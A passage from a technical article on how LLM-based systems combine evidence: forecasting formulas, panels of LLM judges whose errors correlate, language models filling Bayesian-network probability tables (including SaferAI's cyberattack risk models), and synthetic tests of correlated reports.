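The two methods may have used different models. Gemini 3 Flash gave the ratings, but Murphy does not name the model that revised its own probability in this test, and most of the paper's agent experiments used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this test did too, the difference in models explains part of the 4.7-point gap, though probably not much of it. As complete agents with structured notes, the two models scored about one point apart on the full set of questions (73.2 and 72.3). However, the rating instructions asked for only a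 single integer, which may have left Flash less room to reason than an agent has.

### Why the results differ

The two tests gave the formula very different work to do:

| | AuditForecast | Murphy's explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | A calculation made for the question, where possible | Market price, or 50% |
| What receives a ratio | A few factors chosen after the search | Every search result |
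| How the LLM gives the ratio | Directly, as an odds multiplier | Through two typicality ratings |
| Which LLM gives it | The agent's own | Gemini 3 Flash, in separate calls |
| Protection against double counting | Merging factors with a shared cause | Showing earlier evidence, and tempering |

The first two rows probably matter most. AuditForecast puts much of its information into the base probability, and the multipliers only adjust it. In the events where the independence check merged factors, the system kept an average of 1.12 factors, so it usually had just one ratio, which needs no assumption about independence. MYCIN benefited in the same way when only one rule supported a conclusion. Murphy's formula had to get nearly all its information from a series of search results that each mixed relevant and irrelevant text, and errors in the ratings added up over as many as ten steps.

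The way the LLM gave its numbers is harder to assess. Directly requested ratios failed in Murphy's test, but AuditForecast relies on them. Unlike in Murphy's test, AuditForecast's agent judges a factor it has already drawn from its reading, and it can see the base probability and the other factors. It may therefore choose multipliers that lead to a final figure it already finds plausible, as Victor Yu at first adjusted his meningitis rules until the totals came out right. To the extent it does, the formula would record the LLM's overall judgment instead of replacing it. Cao and colleagues did not test for this, but a simple test would be to hide the base probability from the model that sets the multipliers.

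The questions also differed. AuditForecast's questions resolved within a week, and many were about share prices, for which a good quantitative model exists. Murphy's questions ran for weeks or months. Half were market questions, mostly about politics, conflict and sport, where a model for the base probability is harder to find.

The results also conflict less than they appear to. AuditForecast's large tests compared a whole system with a plain search agent, so they are better evidence for a calculated starting point than for Bayes' rule. Only the 37-event comparison tested the formula against the same LLM combining the same factors in prose, and the gap of 0.005 could be due to chance. Murphy's comparison was more direct because it held the evidence fixed, and the LLM did better. An LLM that combines evidence itself may still double count. Other researchers have examined this problem in controlled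 tests with reports of known reliability.

Papamarkou and colleagues proposed learning the strength of each kind of evidence from past outcomes, but neither project tried this. Murphy fitted one number for all evidence, and Cao and colleagues fitted none. AuditForecast would be a convenient place to start, because it records every factor and multiplier and the outcomes become known within days. If outcomes showed that events the agent gave a multiplier of 1.6 should have had 1.3 on average, the system could apply that correction to its next forecasts.

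## Panels of model judges

A forecasting agent usually relies on one LLM, but developers who evaluate models often ask several LLMs the same question, such as whether an answer is correct or a comment is toxic, and combine the verdicts into one label. They do this because human labels cost more and a single judge has quirks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites studies in which a judge's verdict depended on the position of an answer or the wording of the prompt. A panel can average out such quirks if the judges do not share them.

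### Three ways to combine the verdicts

Majority voting gives each judge one vote. Its best-known justification is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. For example, the majority of five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time.

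The log-odds weighted vote gives more accurate judges more weight. If a judge is right with probability p whichever label is true, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of p/(1−p), and its weight is the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.17, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.58, so one 90% judge outvotes five 60% judges but not six. If a judge's accuracy depends on which label is true, its "yes" and "no" verdicts need separate ratios, like PROSPECTOR's LS and LN.

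Adding these weights is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule when the judges' votes are conditionally independent given the true label. Majority voting is the special case in which all judges are equally accurate and the two labels are equally likely beforehand.

The weighted vote requires each judge's accuracy, which an evaluator without correct labels does not have. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate it from the verdicts alone:

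1. Give every item a provisional label, for instance the majority verdict.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy from how often it matches those labels.
3. Use the accuracies to weight the votes, and calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

This works because independent judges can agree often only if they are accurate. Suppose judges A, B and C choose between two labels, and each is equally accurate on both. If A and B have accuracies p and q and err independently, they agree with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q), which means that

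2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When judges answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the rate at which two of them agree depends only on their accuracies. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

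Suppose that A and B are copies of one model with an accuracy of 70%, and C is a separate model with an accuracy of 80%. A and B always agree, and C agrees with each of them on 62% of items. The equations then give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 62%. When C disagrees with the copies, the method gives a 100% probability that C is wrong, although C is right in 63% of such cases.

The Dawid-Skene method thus relies on independence both to combine the votes and to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that such estimators fail when models share errors.

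### Five judges who agree

Suppose an item has two possible labels, equally likely beforehand, and five judges who are each right 80% of the time choose the same one. Each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds that the label is right are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, if the judges err independently, but only 4 to 1 if they always err together, because four of the verdicts then add no evidence.

Real panels lie between these extremes. For example, if one item in ten contains a trap that makes all five judges wrong, and the judges err independently on the rest with 88.9% accuracy, each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. All five are right on about 50% of items and all five are wrong on about 10%, so the odds that a unanimous verdict is correct are only 5 to 1.

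| How the judges' errors are related | Odds that a unanimous label is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Correlation of 0.44, using Clemen and Winkler's effective number | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A shared trap on one item in ten | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Always err together | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The errors in the trap example also have a correlation of 0.44, so the second and third rows differ only in what makes the judges fail together. In the trap example, increasing the panel to ten unanimous judges lowers the odds to 2.8 to 1, because ten judges rarely all agree on an ordinary item but always do on a trap.

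### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But this does not explain all of the agreement, since models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

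Shared errors distort grades as well as votes. Kim and colleagues found that an LLM judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more they agree than their accuracies would imply. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

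*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much correlated errors can weaken a panel. Nine LLMs from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, so the odds that a unanimous verdict was correct were about 10 to 1. For independent judges with the same accuracies, the independence formula implies that about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, or odds of about 5,000 to 1.

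The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. An evaluator would need correct labels to know which judge is best, so using that judge alone is less practical than it looks.

Hard items explain part of the correlation, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead judges that have nothing else in common. To try to remove this effect, Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. Difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from the accuracy that independent judges would have reached. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

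#### Choosing judges from different families

An obvious remedy is to pick judges from different developers. In Kohli's panel, however, pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed developers. Gorbett and colleagues explain why a modest drop in correlation does little. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

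p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept 9.8% of false claims when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Halving each judge's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the figure to 4.2%, so in this range accuracy matters more than whether the judges come from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly.

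Pairwise correlations also don't fully determine how often every judge is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that two panels can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of this shared failure. The rate matters because no vote can choose an answer that none of the judges gave. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's pool failed together on 5.2% of questions, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 questions, so the rate is uncertain, but Chen found a similar excess on coding tasks. The pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the problem is not confined to the older models in Kohli's panel.

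### Adding the dependence to the formula

MYCIN's developers dealt with overlapping evidence by hand. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the overlap from the verdicts. Their method borrows the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose parts influence their neighbours. It gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly the two tend to vote "yes" together once the true label is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

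log-odds of "yes" = constant + one weight for each judge that votes "yes" + one correction for each pair that both vote "yes"

The correction is negative when a joint "yes" is weaker evidence than the two votes counted separately. If the judges influence each other in the same way whichever label is true, the corrections are zero and the formula is a weighted vote. Its weights differ from those for independent judges because they already account for the overlap. For the two copies of one model, each copy would in effect get half a vote.

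Another model assumes that a hidden factor affects all the judges, such as whether an item contains a trap. The judges are then independent once the label and the hidden factor are known, just as the Chernobyl news reports are independent once the interview's content is known. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weak hidden factor produces nearly the same votes as pairwise interactions. A strong one also creates interactions among larger groups of judges, which the pairwise model leaves out. The excess of joint failures that Chen reports could be a sign of such a factor.

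#### Why independence can be confidently wrong

Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges and two equally likely labels. The first judge votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". Multiplying the judges' individual rates, all of them correct, gives a 96.8% probability that the label is "yes", but the true probability is 3.8%. The individual rates do not reflect that the second and third judges almost never vote "yes" together, and that when they do, the label is usually "no".

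The example is contrived. Two of its three judges are wrong more often than right, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. A theorem in the same paper is more worrying because every judge in it is better than chance. When the true label is "no", the votes are only loosely related. When it is "yes", nearly all the judges vote the same way, usually "yes" but sometimes "no". A formula that assumes independence treats a nearly unanimous "no" as overwhelming evidence, so it gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote. The best rule depends only on how lopsided the vote is, whichever way it leans, and its error shrinks to zero as judges are added.

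#### Results on three data sets

For the experiments, ten LLMs judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted every method except plain majority voting to the verdicts without using the correct labels, much as Dawid and Skene did. The accuracies were:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Interactions, same for both labels | Interactions, different for each label |
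|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence between judges added 6 to 10 points to the weighted vote. The estimated interactions were strongest between two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, on all three tasks. On summaries, the judges were nearly independent when the summary was bad and strongly linked when it was good.

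These gains are hard to reconcile with Kohli's results, where no stable method of combining votes closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges. One method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one data set but did worse than majority voting on another. Neither project tested its methods on the other's data, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Majority voting may have been an unusually weak baseline for Balasubramanian and colleagues. About half of the summaries were correct, so its 56% accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, and most judges probably leaned towards the same label. A formula can correct such a lean, but it can do much less when the judges make the same mistake on particular items and the votes show no sign of it. Their main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which was the hardest competitor to beat in Kohli's tests.

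Like Pathfinder's network, the most flexible model requires estimating many numbers. With ten judges, it needs two for each of the 45 pairs. The evaluators estimated them from 1,000 to 3,000 items, but someone with 100 items would probably do better with a simpler formula.

### Estimating reliability without modelling shared errors

Two other methods from 2026 estimate how reliable each judge is but treat the judges as independent. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces BT-σ, for judges that compare two texts and give the probability that one is better. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a quality score and predicts preferences from the difference between two scores. BT-σ divides that difference by a number σ for each judge. If the scores differ by 2, BT-σ predicts that a judge with σ = 1 will give the better text a probability of 88%, and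 a judge with σ = 4 will give it 62%. The method fits the scores and σ values to all the comparisons together, without human labels.

Without σ, the method is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities first, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the weighting. Qian and colleagues measured how well the rankings from eight small LLMs correlated with human rankings. On summaries, the average correlation was 0.494 without σ and about 0.505 with it. On dialogue, it was about 0.585 and 0.598. The best single judge on summaries scored 0.504, about the same as the weighted panel.

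The estimated σ mostly reflects whether a judge is consistent, for instance whether it avoids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Consistency is a reasonable clue to quality, but a judge that always preferred the longer text would be perfectly consistent. If most of the panel had that habit, BT-σ would give those judges more weight. Qian and colleagues caution that better agreement does not mean the judges no longer share biases.

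In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) adapted the Dawid-Skene method to nine small LLMs that answered questions themselves instead of judging others' answers. Each model has a single reliability, which becomes a log-odds weight. Each model also answered every question eight times, so that the formula could use the spread of its answers. On 1,560 questions, the results were:

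| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, spread of answers | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights estimated from correct labels, spread of answers | 76.2% |
| Weights estimated without labels, spread of answers | 76.9% |

So weights estimated from agreement alone were as good as weights estimated from correct labels. Rozza and colleagues noticed that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. They tried adding a "lure", a wrong answer that can attract a whole group of models, but accuracy fell slightly.

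The dependence did affect the probabilities. On average the method gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1%, but it was right only 76.9% of the time. Some of this overconfidence probably arises because the formula counts eight answers from one model as eight independent reports, a problem that a panel of separate judges does not have. Once the weights are fixed, this does not change which answer wins, so the method can remain accurate while its probabilities become useless, as with the simple Bayesian classifier.

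#### When a plain average is enough

Weights help most when the judges differ widely in accuracy. The nine models in Rozza and colleagues' test ranged from 24% to 75%, and the worst was so inaccurate that its vote counted against the answer it chose. Kohli's nine judges ranged only from 64% to 72%. With log-odds weights, the vote of Kohli's best judge counts about 1.3 times as much as the worst's, and any five judges still outvote the other four. Weighting by accuracy raised that panel's score by just 0.2 points, as one would expect with such similar weights.

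The amount of data matters too. *AGORA* (2026) combines judges' ratings with a model that also estimates reliability. The more the judges differ, the greater its advantage over the plain mean and the fewer items it needs to overtake the mean. The Dawid-Skene method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when its own assumptions hold. Like BT-σ, *AGORA* inherits any bias that all the judges share.

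When a panel judges computer code, an evaluator can replace one judge's vote with the result of running the tests. Shu (2026) found in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that this left the panel's effective number of votes almost unchanged. Replacing one vote can alter only decisions with a margin of one, but on three coding benchmarks the panel's errors and the useful corrections were concentrated in those decisions. The evaluator can therefore save money by running the tests only when the margin is one. This leaves every unanimous mistake in place, and catching those would require letting a failed test overrule the whole panel.

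## Bayesian networks filled in by a language model

Learning from votes how the judges on a panel depend on one another takes a great many verdicts. A Bayesian network doesn't need that record, because its author draws the dependencies as arrows before any evidence arrives. Building the network takes its author a lot of work, as Pathfinder's pathologist found. An LLM can give a probability in seconds, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that this makes risk models with thousands of estimates practical.

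Some researchers keep a published graph and ask an LLM only for the probabilities. Others let the LLM choose the variables, and one group also has it do the arithmetic.

### The questions behind a probability table

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and its conditional probability table has a row for every combination of their values. If breathlessness has two yes-or-no parents, lung cancer and bronchitis, its table needs four rows. Each additional parent multiplies the number of rows by the number of values it can take, so a variable with five three-valued parents needs 243 rows.

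To fill the table, a program describes the variables to the LLM and asks about one row at a time. For example, given that lung cancer is false and bronchitis is true, what is the probability that breathlessness is true? It can then ask separately for the probability that breathlessness is false. Some invented answers:

| Lung cancer | Bronchitis | Answer for "breathless" | Answer for "not breathless" | Probability in the table |
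|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |
| No | Yes | 0.80 | 0.45 | 64% |
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |

The answers for bronchitis alone add up to 1.25, so the program divides both by 1.25. The result, 64%, is between the 80% the LLM gave and the 55% its other answer implies. The finished table doesn't show that the two answers disagreed, just as PROSPECTOR's interpolation hid the contradictions in a geologist's numbers.

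If every row adds up to 100%, a network's tables define a single consistent probability distribution, so they cannot contradict one another. They can still contradict the LLM's other answers. For example, if 2% of people have lung cancer and 10% have bronchitis, independently, the table implies that about 17% of people are breathless, but the LLM might say 8% when asked directly. At least one of the LLM's numbers would then be wrong, and the error would go unnoticed unless someone asked the extra question.

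### Eighty published networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Nafar, Venable and colleagues measured how good such answers are. They gave eight LLMs the published arrows of eighty networks and asked for the probability tables. The networks came from a public collection drawn from academic papers and covered subjects from medicine to engineering. The LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

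They compared asking about each value separately and rescaling the answers, as in the breathlessness table, with asking for a whole row at once. Separate questions gave better tables with seven of the eight models, but a row with five values takes five queries instead of one.

The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, weighted by how often each outcome happens. A perfect estimate scores 0. If an event's true probability is 20%, an estimate of 50% scores 0.28 in base 2 and an estimate of 1% scores 0.62. A confident mistake therefore scores worse than giving every value the same probability, which makes equal probabilities a hard baseline to beat.

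With separate questions, six of the eight models beat it by a statistically significant margin (5% level). The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than ordinary models from the same companies. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variables' names at random, the advantage disappeared, so the LLMs were using the meaning of the questions. The worst tables came from the probabilities that an LLM assigns internally to the words for each value. They were worse than random numbers, perhaps partly because the method gave a zero to any value outside the LLM's 20 most likely words. KL divergence penalizes zeros heavily, and zeros had also caused many of Pathfinder's early errors.

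Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with nearly certain events and worst on networks with uncertain events, which suggests overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern.

The published tables are an imperfect standard of truth. Some came from data, others from experts, and a few authors made theirs up for demonstration. A low score thus means that the LLMs agree with the literature, which they may have seen in training.

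### Mixing the estimates with data

Nafar and colleagues then treated the LLM as an expert whose opinion counts as a certain number of imaginary observations. If the LLM gives a value the probability q, and the value occurs c times among the n real cases that match the row, the combined estimate is

(αq + c) / (α + n)

where α is the number of imaginary observations. With no matching cases the estimate stays at q, and with many it approaches the observed frequency.

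Combining GPT-4o's estimates with three sampled cases gave better tables than thirty cases alone or the LLM alone. The same formula did worse at every sample size when equal probabilities replaced the LLM's. Data alone gave the best tables only with 10,000 cases. In these tests α was one divided by the total number of cases, so with three cases the LLM's estimate counted as a third of an observation. If that estimate is 20% and the row's only matching case is positive, the combined estimate is 80%. The LLM's estimates therefore mattered mainly in rows with no data, of which a large table has many.

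A second test used the networks to classify cases from nine real data sets. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.50, and GPT-4o scored 0.54 when it reasoned about each case without a network.

| Source of the probabilities | Simple Bayes, with no arrows between findings | Arrows learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.61 | 0.57 |
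| 10 cases | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 10 cases and GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| All training cases | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All training cases and GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gain with ten cases is slightly overstated, because Nafar and colleagues used the remaining training cases to choose α. With all the data, the gain was not statistically significant.

The table shows that leaving out every arrow between findings did no harm here, and GPT-4o's own estimates worked slightly better without them. Leaving out arrows makes the probability tables shorter and the judgments simpler. Classification can also work well despite a good deal of double counting, as it did for the Leeds program.

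The averages don't show that GPT-4o failed badly on two data sets. With the learned arrows, its tables scored 0.23 on a data set called Pokemon and 0.24 on one for predicting the party of US representatives from their votes, both far below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Unrelated errors would have pulled the scores towards 0.50, so many of the numbers must have been wrong in the same direction. With the same arrows, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.62 on Pokemon and 0.93 on the votes, although it gave whole rows at once. Mixing GPT-4o's estimates with all the training cases left the Pokemon score at 0.62 and lowered the score on the votes from 0.94 to 0.91.

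### BIRD: fitting the numbers to coarse judgments

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, had an LLM choose the variables as well. BIRD estimates which of two outcomes is more likely, such as whether a town should build a charging station for electric cars at a certain place. It works in four steps:

1. The LLM writes ten sentences for each outcome about situations that would favour it. It condenses them into factors with possible values, and says which outcome each value supports.
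2. A program draws 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value. The LLM rates each one on a scale of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program turns into numbers. "Likely", for instance, becomes 80%.
3. The program searches for one probability per factor value that reproduces the 128 ratings as closely as possible.
4. For a new case, the LLM says which factor values the description implies. The program averages over the factors that the description leaves open, treating all their values as equally likely.

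The formula in step 3 multiplies odds, starting from a prior of 50%. Two factors at 75% have odds of 3 each, so the combined odds are 9, or a probability of 90%. This is the old product of likelihood ratios, and it assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome. The 1982 formula from which Feng and colleagues derived it has an exponent for each factor, which could reduce the weight of overlapping factors, much like tempering. They set every exponent to 1 because they reasoned that the factors should cover different aspects of the question.

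The fitting partly makes up for this. Suppose the LLM lists "on a main road" and "heavy traffic" as separate factors, although they nearly always go together. It rates a site with both as 80%, a site with one as 50%, and a site with neither as 20%. The fitted probability for each favourable value is then 67%, or odds of 2, and multiplying the two gives odds of 4, which is the correct 80%. But if a description mentions only the main road, the program assumes a 50% chance of heavy traffic and averages 80% and 50% to get 65%, when the right answer is close to 80%. MYCIN's developers had the same problem when they reduced the certainty factors of overlapping rules. An arrow between the two factors would solve it, but BIRD has no such arrows.

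To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues showed people 350 pairs of situations and asked which one favoured the outcome more, or whether they were equal. The F1 scores against these human judgments were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 reasons and gives each situation a probability | 0.289 |
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| BIRD's factors, counting the share that favour the outcome | 0.532 |
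| GPT-4 compares the two situations side by side | 0.540 |
| BIRD's formula with fixed values of 75%, 50% and 25% | 0.568 |
| BIRD's formula with fitted values | 0.588 |

The three BIRD rows used Llama 3.1, a weaker model than GPT-4. Most of the gain over direct probabilities came from splitting the question into factors, since counting the factors scored 0.532 and the fitting added 0.020. The test also can't detect overconfidence, because it checks only which of two probabilities is higher, and pushing all of them towards 0% or 100% would not change that.

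BIRD's advantage was smaller when the task was to pick the likelier outcome. With Llama 3.1, it beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three data sets by 1.5 to 1.7 points. With Llama 2, it did better on one data set and worse on the other two, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. These comparisons excluded all cases where the description matched none of the factors.

### BayesAgent: a graph inside the prompt

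*BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2026) leaves the most to the LLM. The LLM names a few hidden variables, decides which depend on which, and describes each dependence in words instead of a table. In response to a single prompt, it then goes through the variables and writes down a probability for each and for the final answer. In one test, the LLM answered questions about a picture using a caption and a written explanation, and one hidden variable was whether the caption and explanation matched.

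No program multiplies the table entries, so the last probability may not follow from the earlier ones. The LLM uses the arrows as a guide to what to consider, and in that respect the method is closer to Murphy's structured note than to Pathfinder.

The program does one real calculation, at the end. It asks the LLM the same question three times and combines the answers with the average probability the LLM stated, using the same kind of formula as Nafar and colleagues. If all three answers are A, the average stated probability for A is 70%, and that probability counts as 2 observations, the result is (3 + 1.4)/5 = 88%. The formula treats the three answers as independent, but they all come from one model, and if they merely repeat one another, 88% is too high. Huang and colleagues set the weight of the stated probability by fitting it to examples with known answers, which can offset the repetition.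 A weight of 20 instead of 2 would lower the result to 74%.

On 4,241 science questions, a small Llama model using this method was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the most accurate baseline. Its stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with nearly 9 for the best-calibrated baseline. With the prompt alone, the difference was 1.7 points, so the final calculation contributed little to calibration.

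Huang and colleagues tested one hidden variable by shuffling the written explanations for 603 picture questions so that they no longer matched. The LLM reported a mismatch in 87% of these cases, but also in 22% of the cases where the explanation was correct. A wrong value for a hidden variable distorts the estimates for every variable that depends on it. They did not check the LLM's arrows against a known graph.

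### Simulated experts in models of cyberattack

SaferAI has used this approach to estimate how much more damage hackers will do with AI's help, a question with hardly any data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine Bayesian networks, each for one kind of attack. They calculate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Most of these factors depend on the hardest task that the attackers' AI can solve in one of two hacking benchmarks.

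The probability that an attack succeeds is a product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Ignoring dependence between steps can make this product too small, whereas ignoring it between pieces of evidence can make the evidence look too strong. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of ten steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step 10% of the time. About 17% of attempts complete all ten. But each step succeeds half of the time on average, so multiplying the ten probabilities as if the steps were independent gives only 0.1%.

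Murray and colleagues reduced this error by asking for the probability of each step given success in the one before, which would give 8% in the example. That estimate is still too low, because nine successes are stronger evidence of an attacker's skill than one. Their shortcut is exact only if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, and if the expert takes this into account. For alternative techniques, they used the formula P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which has the same form as MYCIN's function for two favourable rules. It assumes the techniques fail independently, so its result is too high if one security patch would block both.

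The models leave out other arrows altogether. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about the models, objected that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that heavy losses make defenders spend more. A member of the team agreed that the models treat these quantities as independent. Modelling the links would have meant asking experts for still more numbers, and the team doubted that poor estimates of them would help. A loop in which damage changes defences and defences change damage is also hard to represent in a Bayesian network, because its arrows may not form a circle.

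Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, each giving 50 estimates per round. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues compared the two groups on the ransomware model. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

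Multiplying the estimates compounds a bias like this. If an estimator puts the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage each at half the true figure, the product is an eighth of what it should be. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the LLM's. Nobody knows whether the humans or the LLM came closer to the truth, because no record links benchmark scores to real losses.

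The LLM's answers were also inconsistent with one another. For some factors, it estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only an easier task, although the prompt stated that the more capable AI could do both. The total risk based on the humans' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, possibly because they saw all the tasks at once.

In two of the nine models, today's AI appears to reduce the damage, partly because the figures without AI came from historical data and had long upper tails, while the LLM gave narrow, symmetrical ranges. The average of a quantity is roughly (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the damage without AI is $1 million to $15 million with a best guess of $2 million, which averages $4 million. If the LLM estimates the damage with AI at $1.5 million to $3 million with a best guess of $2.1 million,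 the average falls to $2.15 million, although the best guess has risen.

### When one model supplies every number

Several attempts to make one LLM's errors differ have failed. The five invented experts disagreed less than the humans did. When Murray and colleagues showed them the group's estimates and asked again, the quality of their answers changed little, whereas a second round usually improves human panels' estimates. Nafar and colleagues asked the same question up to five times and tried other prompts, including one that described the purpose of the whole network. Neither repeating the question nor changing the prompt made a meaningful difference over the eighty networks. Different LLMs would provide some variety, within the limits seen in panels of judges.

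A handful of real cases improved the tables of the eighty networks more than any change to the questions did. SaferAI could not do this for attacks by intelligence agencies, because the agencies publish neither their successes nor their failures. Instead, one cybersecurity expert checked all of the LLM's estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

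## Letting the language model combine the evidence itself

Instead of using a formula to combine the evidence, a developer can show the LLM all of it and ask for one probability, as Murphy's forecasting agent did. This avoids assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent, but it only helps if the LLM accounts for their dependence correctly. That is hard to check on real questions because nobody knows the correct probability. Shao and colleagues therefore invented evidence for which a program can calculate the exact probability.

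### Six reports from two sources

In each of Shao and colleagues' 2,976 cases, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that it is 1. Two sources each take a reading of the state and issue three reports of that reading, some of which contain random copying errors. Any single report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between the errors in one source's reports is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 cases at each level.

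The structure is the same as that of the news stories about Chernobyl, with the source's reading in place of the interview. At a correlation of 0.3, a reading is right 74.9% of the time, and each report miscopies it 19.9% of the time. Suppose all three reports from one source are "1". The reading was either 1 or 0, so the probability of these reports is a sum of two terms:

- if the state is 1: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387
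- if the state is 0: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio is 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports would have 1.86³, or 6.4. Raising 1.86 to the power 1.702 gives 2.87, so the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones. The other levels work the same way:

| Correlation | Reading is right | Report miscopies it | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | A prior of 50% becomes |
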